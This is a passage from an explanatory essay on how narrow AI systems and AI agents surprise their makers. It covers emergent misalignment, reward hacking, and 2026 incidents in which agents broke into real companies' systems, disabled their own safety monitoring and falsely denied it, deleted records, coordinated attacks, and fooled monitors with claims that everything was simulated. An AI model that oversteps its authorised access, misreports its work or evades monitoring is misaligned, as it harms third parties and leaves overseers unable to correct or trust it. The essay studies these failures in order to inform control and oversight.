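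The causes are still disputed. The futures exchange pointed out that the selling program made up less than 9 per cent of trading while it ran. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell, which suggests that their programs worked normally throughout. In 2015 US authorities charged a trader in London, Navinder Singh Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2017) blames the badly designed sale in an already unsettled market and finds no support for the idea that his orders caused the crash. In each account, the harm came from many programs and people reacting to each other, which a test of the selling program alone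 would not have revealed.

### A drug-discovery model with a new purpose

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that proposes new molecules for medicines. The model normally avoids molecules it predicts will be toxic. For a conference on the misuse of science, researchers at the company that owned the model changed it to favor toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

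Nobody made any of the molecules, so no harm followed. Many of the predictions may also have been wrong, and producing a dangerous chemical takes materials and skills that a list does not provide. The model behaved exactly as instructed. The researchers were surprised by how little they had to change, and wrote that they had worked in drug discovery for years without seriously considering this kind of misuse. A model that can predict toxicity well enough to help people avoid it can also help them look for it, so a model restricted to chemistry can still be used for purposes other than medicine.

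### Restrictions on training

#### Emergent misalignment

Developers often adapt a general language model to one job by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on a small set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. When asked a selection of open questions on other subjects, the fine-tuned version of GPT-4o gave seriously misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave almost none. Some answers said that AI should enslave people, and others gave dangerous advice to users who were bored or unhappy.

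In the experiment's controls, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises, the effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. In the educational version, the assistant's answers were the same as in the original insecure-code data, but the user asked for flawed code in order to teach a class. The flaws alone therefore did not cause the change. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant harms a user who trusts it.

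Other teams soon reproduced the effect with training data that contained no code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. They got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and found the effect even in very small models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers at OpenAI (2025) traced it partly to a pattern of internal activity that they associate with toxic characters in the training text. They also found that further training on a few hundred good examples restored the model's normal behaviour.

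*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead treats the effect as an erosion of earlier safety training. Both explanations may be partly right, but erosion alone does not explain why training on secure code did not harm the models. Either way, narrow training changed the models broadly. The experiments took place in laboratories and harmed nobody, but a company that fine-tunes a model for one job and tests it only on that job could miss the problem.

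Anthropic later found a link with specification gaming. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat on the tests. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging research code. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but mostly did not misbehave in other ways. As with the educational code, what the model learned from an action depended on what the context implied about it.

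#### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can also leave material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological weapons out of a fairly small language model's training data. The model showed much less knowledge of the subject, performed as well as before on unrelated tasks, and resisted substantial later training on the missing material. It could still use such information when it was supplied in a prompt, so filtering did not protect against a user who already had the right documents.

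Filtering worked less well for hacking in a much more capable model. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. By one measure the effect was large, because the share of the test that the model failed doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the new one still gained 48 points, compared with the 57.5 it would have gained without the filter.

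The subject matter probably explains part of the difference. Knowledge about a particular pathogen consists largely of specific facts, which a model cannot easily work out if they are missing from its training data. Hacking depends much more on understanding how software works and fails, which a model also needs to write and repair programs. Moonshot could not have removed all of that understanding without making the model worse at the work its customers want. The company also published the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, so other people can train it further on the missing material.

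The score measures what the model can do in a test and is not evidence that anyone has used it for an attack. But it shows that what developers left out of training is a poor guide to what a capable model can't do.

### How much the cases prove

A collection of surprising cases does not show how often systems surprise researchers. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. Ninety surprises would be a rate of 9 per cent if there were 1,000 experiments, but less than one in ten thousand if there were a million.

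The AI Incident Database includes the boat race even though OpenAI called it harmless, so the number of entries in such a database does not measure how much damage AI has done.

Most narrow systems do roughly what people expect. Spam filters misjudge some messages and route planners choose some bad roads, but these errors are familiar. OpenAI's article on the boat race says that imperfect measures of success often work well. Specification gaming can also be hard to produce deliberately. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 types of loophole, built to study how models learn to cheat. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used do not readily apply cheating learned on one problem to others, whereas GPT-OSS models do so much more easily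 after fine-tuning on examples.

Controlled experiments are better evidence than anecdotes because they show how often a failure occurs and what happens when the conditions change. Wang and colleagues played thousands of games, and Betley and colleagues compared several training sets. But these researchers chose systems and conditions in which they hoped to find something, so their percentages apply to those conditions and not to narrow systems in general.

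Even a few cases are enough to show that a system confined to one task can surprise its makers. Whether a surprise does harm seems to depend more on what the system is connected to than on how clever it is. The selling program in the Flash Crash was one of the simplest systems described here, but it did the clearest damage because it was trading in a live market. The radio circuit and the braking software did no damage, partly because someone examined their suspiciously good scores while they were still on a workbench or in a simulator. Drivers in Germany could not examine the software that set their petrol prices, and even the economists who studied it had to infer from the prices which stations were using it.

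## What has happened when AI agents are tested and used

Unlike a pricing program, which can only set prices, a general-purpose AI agent can write software, search the internet and work on one task for hours. During tests in 2026, agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered real organisations' computer systems without permission.

Such an incident has three possible explanations, and more than one can be true. The containment may have been faulty, the agent may have pursued its task recklessly, or the agent may have outmatched overseers who were doing their job properly. Only the third explanation would directly support the claim that people cannot control systems that outperform them. Faulty containment is a human mistake, and even a simple system can pursue its task recklessly, as the boat in CoastRunners did.

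### Anthropic's four incidents

Developers often test a model's hacking skills with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three exercises in which Claude models broke into real organisations. Anthropic added a fourth in a longer assessment that September. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where they could search, but a configuration error had left the machines online.

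| Model | What it did | What it did about signs that its target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it | Repeatedly concluded that it was still in a simulation |
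| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

Faulty containment was clearly part of the cause. Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the machines had been offline as intended, and admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on that one layer of defence. In July, the company thought that faulty containment explained most of what had happened. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations.

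By September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the original runs and changed the evidence the models saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown the same evidence piece by piece without the earlier context. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue. The company also said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

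The reruns also weakened the most reassuring finding from July. Anthropic had noted that its newest model, the internal research model, stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but in most of the reruns that model continued its attack. Opus 4.7 continued much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

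Newer models did better in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, but still not well. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test, so they may take such actions less often on the real internet.

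#### Whether anyone was watching

These incidents provide little evidence that the models outmatched their overseers, because nobody was overseeing them closely. In the first three, the models used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of work, and neither Anthropic nor the company that built the exercises noticed the internet connection at the time.

Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July. It began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and found the first three incidents the next day, the earliest of which dated from April. By the end of July it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic found the fourth incident, which dated from January, in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates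 AI systems. The only quick response came from the software repository, whose automatic security system removed Mythos 5's package in less than an hour.

Anthropic easily regained control of the agents by stopping the tests, since no model had copied itself elsewhere. The damage was harder to undo because Mythos 5 had already used credentials from one of the 15 systems to enter a security company's database.

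Monitoring might have failed in the Mythos 5 incident even if someone had been watching. When Anthropic later ran one of its existing monitors on the record of the incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. It flagged about 50 per cent when researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only its instructions, actions and results. The monitor could recognise the attack but accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Weak judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments made a similar mistake, accepting a critic's statements instead of checking them. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour, though the company built them after learning of these failures.

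Similar incidents at other companies suggest that the problem does not come only from how Anthropic trains its models. In early August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had found ways around another company's security, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Google confirmed a similar case in September, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

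### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's July incident is better evidence that AI agents can outmatch their overseers. Its agents escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour, mainly from 7 to 13 July, and found that they had used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days. Some of OpenAI's models also tried to hide misconduct by deleting or altering records of their actions, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026).

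The agents had therefore found a flaw that their overseers had missed, cooperated with each other, and in some cases tried to conceal what they did. Lampson's warning that nobody can list every channel out of a complex system applies here. But OpenAI had also missed chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports signs of trouble well before the attack, some of which OpenAI acknowledged "could have triggered an earlier response". According to Fortune (2026), the agents had plenty of time and money to spend on an impossible task and ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products.

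OpenAI's training may also have encouraged the recklessness. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their intended tools did not work, and some were rewarded for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead broke into the original, copied the answer and earned the reward for success.

Anthropic tested this explanation with a simplified simulation of the attack. The simulation made the necessary flaws easy to exploit, so it measured willingness more than skill. None of its eight ordinary models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards did so in 38 per cent of runs. This fits MacDiarmid and colleagues' earlier finding that cheating learned in training can spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. It also suggests that developers can reduce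 the danger by repairing faulty training tasks, although they must first find them.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its reviewers could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of its training environments. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. They may have been able to judge any one task, but they had too many to review.

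### OpenAI's other published cases

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October. The earliest was from January and most were from May or June, but OpenAI often took months to discover or disclose them.

In one case from June, an agent was trying to get hospital data from a government website that OpenAI did not name. When the site blocked it, the agent got round the restrictions and downloaded 24 years of records. In another case, on 26 June, a model used a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to pay for something it needed to finish a test, which OpenAI discovered in September. Both models' written reasoning raised doubts about going ahead, but in the wallet case it then concluded that the money was "effectively abandoned".

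These two cases look mainly like reckless pursuit of a task. Each model had already raised the ethical question and then dismissed it, so a reminder in the instructions seems unlikely to be enough. Containment was also weaker than it could have been, and OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing.

Automated oversight also failed. An AI system that graded the hospital-data task marked some of the agent's answers correct and others incorrect, without consistently flagging how the agent had obtained them. As Yoshua Bengio, who proposed the Scientist AI, has explained, "When the scoring program does not see the cheating, it pays out anyway". In a case from 6 October, one of OpenAI's automated graders tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

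An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay was also a failure of control, because the government could not respond to a breach it did not know about.

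#### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October. On 3 October, an agent was repairing some software. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat history, and it took this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's monitor so that the code would match an example it was following. It then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

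Faulty containment only partly explains these cases. The agents did not have to escape, because their ordinary work gave them access to the monitoring code. That access was a design weakness. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them. This resembles the shutdown tests in which models were unsure which instruction took priority. The false denial is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. It could have been deliberate deception or an inaccurate report of the agent's own work, and these need different remedies. Either way, a supervisor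 cannot rely on an agent's account of whether its monitor is running.

#### How long the problems went unnoticed

| Case | When it happened | When people learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic found it in August |
| Anthropic's other three incidents | From April | Anthropic found them on 24 July |
| Medicare portal | June | The Australian government learned of it in September |
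| Cryptocurrency payment | 26 June | OpenAI found it in September |
| Hugging Face | Mainly 7–13 July | OpenAI claimed responsibility on 21 July |
| Weakened monitoring | Early October | OpenAI published the cases on 20 October |

The October cases were discovered much faster than most of the spring cases, after OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all its training and evaluation traffic. Detection may have improved, but the October cases that take longest to discover may also not have been found yet.

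### Incidents nobody has reported

Companies decide what to publish about their own failures. On 4 September, outside researchers described an episode that OpenAI had not disclosed, as the company acknowledged the next day. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI said that it had considered the case similar to ones it had already shared, and that the field has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

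*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of cases up to mid-2026, includes 24 from public sources, and 21 of these come from Anthropic's own reports on its models. Companies that publish more will appear to have more incidents, so this count is not evidence that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often than other companies' agents.

The number of runs in which nothing went wrong is also mostly unknown, though Anthropic has given some figures. Its first review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and six of them led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. But Anthropic has not said how many of those runs were online. If only 600 were, the rate among them would be one in 100. The company later searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Claude did much of the reading in that search,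 so it could have missed a case where the model's reasoning was persuasive.

Most of these incidents also occurred in tests, often without the safeguards that released products have. Anthropic calculated that the safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked the first three incidents. The tests may therefore make ordinary use look more dangerous than it is, although the October cases arose during routine coding work inside OpenAI.

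These incidents show that AI agents already cause problems their developers failed to prevent. None of the systems was better than people in every field, so the incidents are not direct evidence of what would happen with superintelligence. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that without better safeguards, a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. Nothing on this scale had happened by early December. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that OpenAI also doubted that the industry had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

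### Control given up by choice

Nobody meant to let agents break into Hugging Face, but people also hand decisions to AI systems deliberately. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that many such choices could together end human control. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people pass them on.
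2. AI systems will take over more of these roles as they become better or cheaper, because any company or country that refuses to use them will fall behind.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies can more easily ignore its citizens, as some governments that live on oil revenue do.
4. Changes in one area make those in others harder to reverse. Companies that grow rich from AI can buy political influence and use it to protect their position.

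At the end of this process, people would be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", as Chin and colleagues quote the paper, though they might still live comfortably. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence compared with AI systems, from absolute disempowerment, in which they also lose the ability to secure what they need. They recommend measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting the influence of AI systems and strengthening people's influence.

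The third step is the most doubtful. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their support because they vote, so democracies can protect people the economy does not need. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes matter only because officials, judges and soldiers act on the result, and that AI systems might take over those jobs too. Whether votes still mattered would then depend on who could give those systems orders.

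Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people, who may keep the right to decide, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. For example, a company that lets an AI system plan its deliveries has not lost control if it can still replace the system next month, but it comes closer to losing control when nobody on the staff remembers how to plan a route.

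#### How much people still direct

AI companies have delegated more of their work to AI than almost anyone else. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is rough at best.

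Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Comparing the remaining 12 per cent or so with Anthropic's 26 per cent does not show which company has delegated more, because the two figures measure different things. Google DeepMind's figures show why the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of control, since an engineer can decide what a program should do without typing any of it.

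Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) that each Anthropic engineer now contributes over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Someone who contributed 100 lines a day then would contribute more than 4,500 now. Few people could read that much code carefully every day, let alone look for the silent faults that Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed in much smaller tasks. Engineers who review only a sample or rely on automated checks may still direct the work, but they have less control over the details.

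Convenience can also shape the models themselves. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 before its release. One was trained on impossible tasks and rewarded for accepting failure instead of getting round an obstacle. The other was trained without those tasks and was also penalised for asking the user unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on the safety tests of the time. Anthropic chose it, partly because it interrupted them less. The company now considers leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake that probably made the model more reckless.

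#### The dispute over superintelligence

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever hand such decisions to a superintelligence. Axios reported on 25 November (*Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

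Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026) reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI system that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Wang and Altman run rivals of Anthropic, so all three men had commercial reasons to present themselves as defending human control. None of them argued that AI should rule, so their public positions were closer than the dispute made them seem. The harder disagreement is over which decisions people can safely delegate to AI and how they could take back control of those decisions.

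Amodei's distinction works well for a single car, whose passenger chooses the destination and can get out. It is harder to apply when AI systems complete millions of tasks that together shape a society, such as deciding who gets a loan, which patients see a doctor first and what research a laboratory pursues. Each task may be limited and done for a human customer, but a government that wanted to change the overall result would need people who understood the systems well enough to redirect them, and a way to keep essential services running meanwhile.
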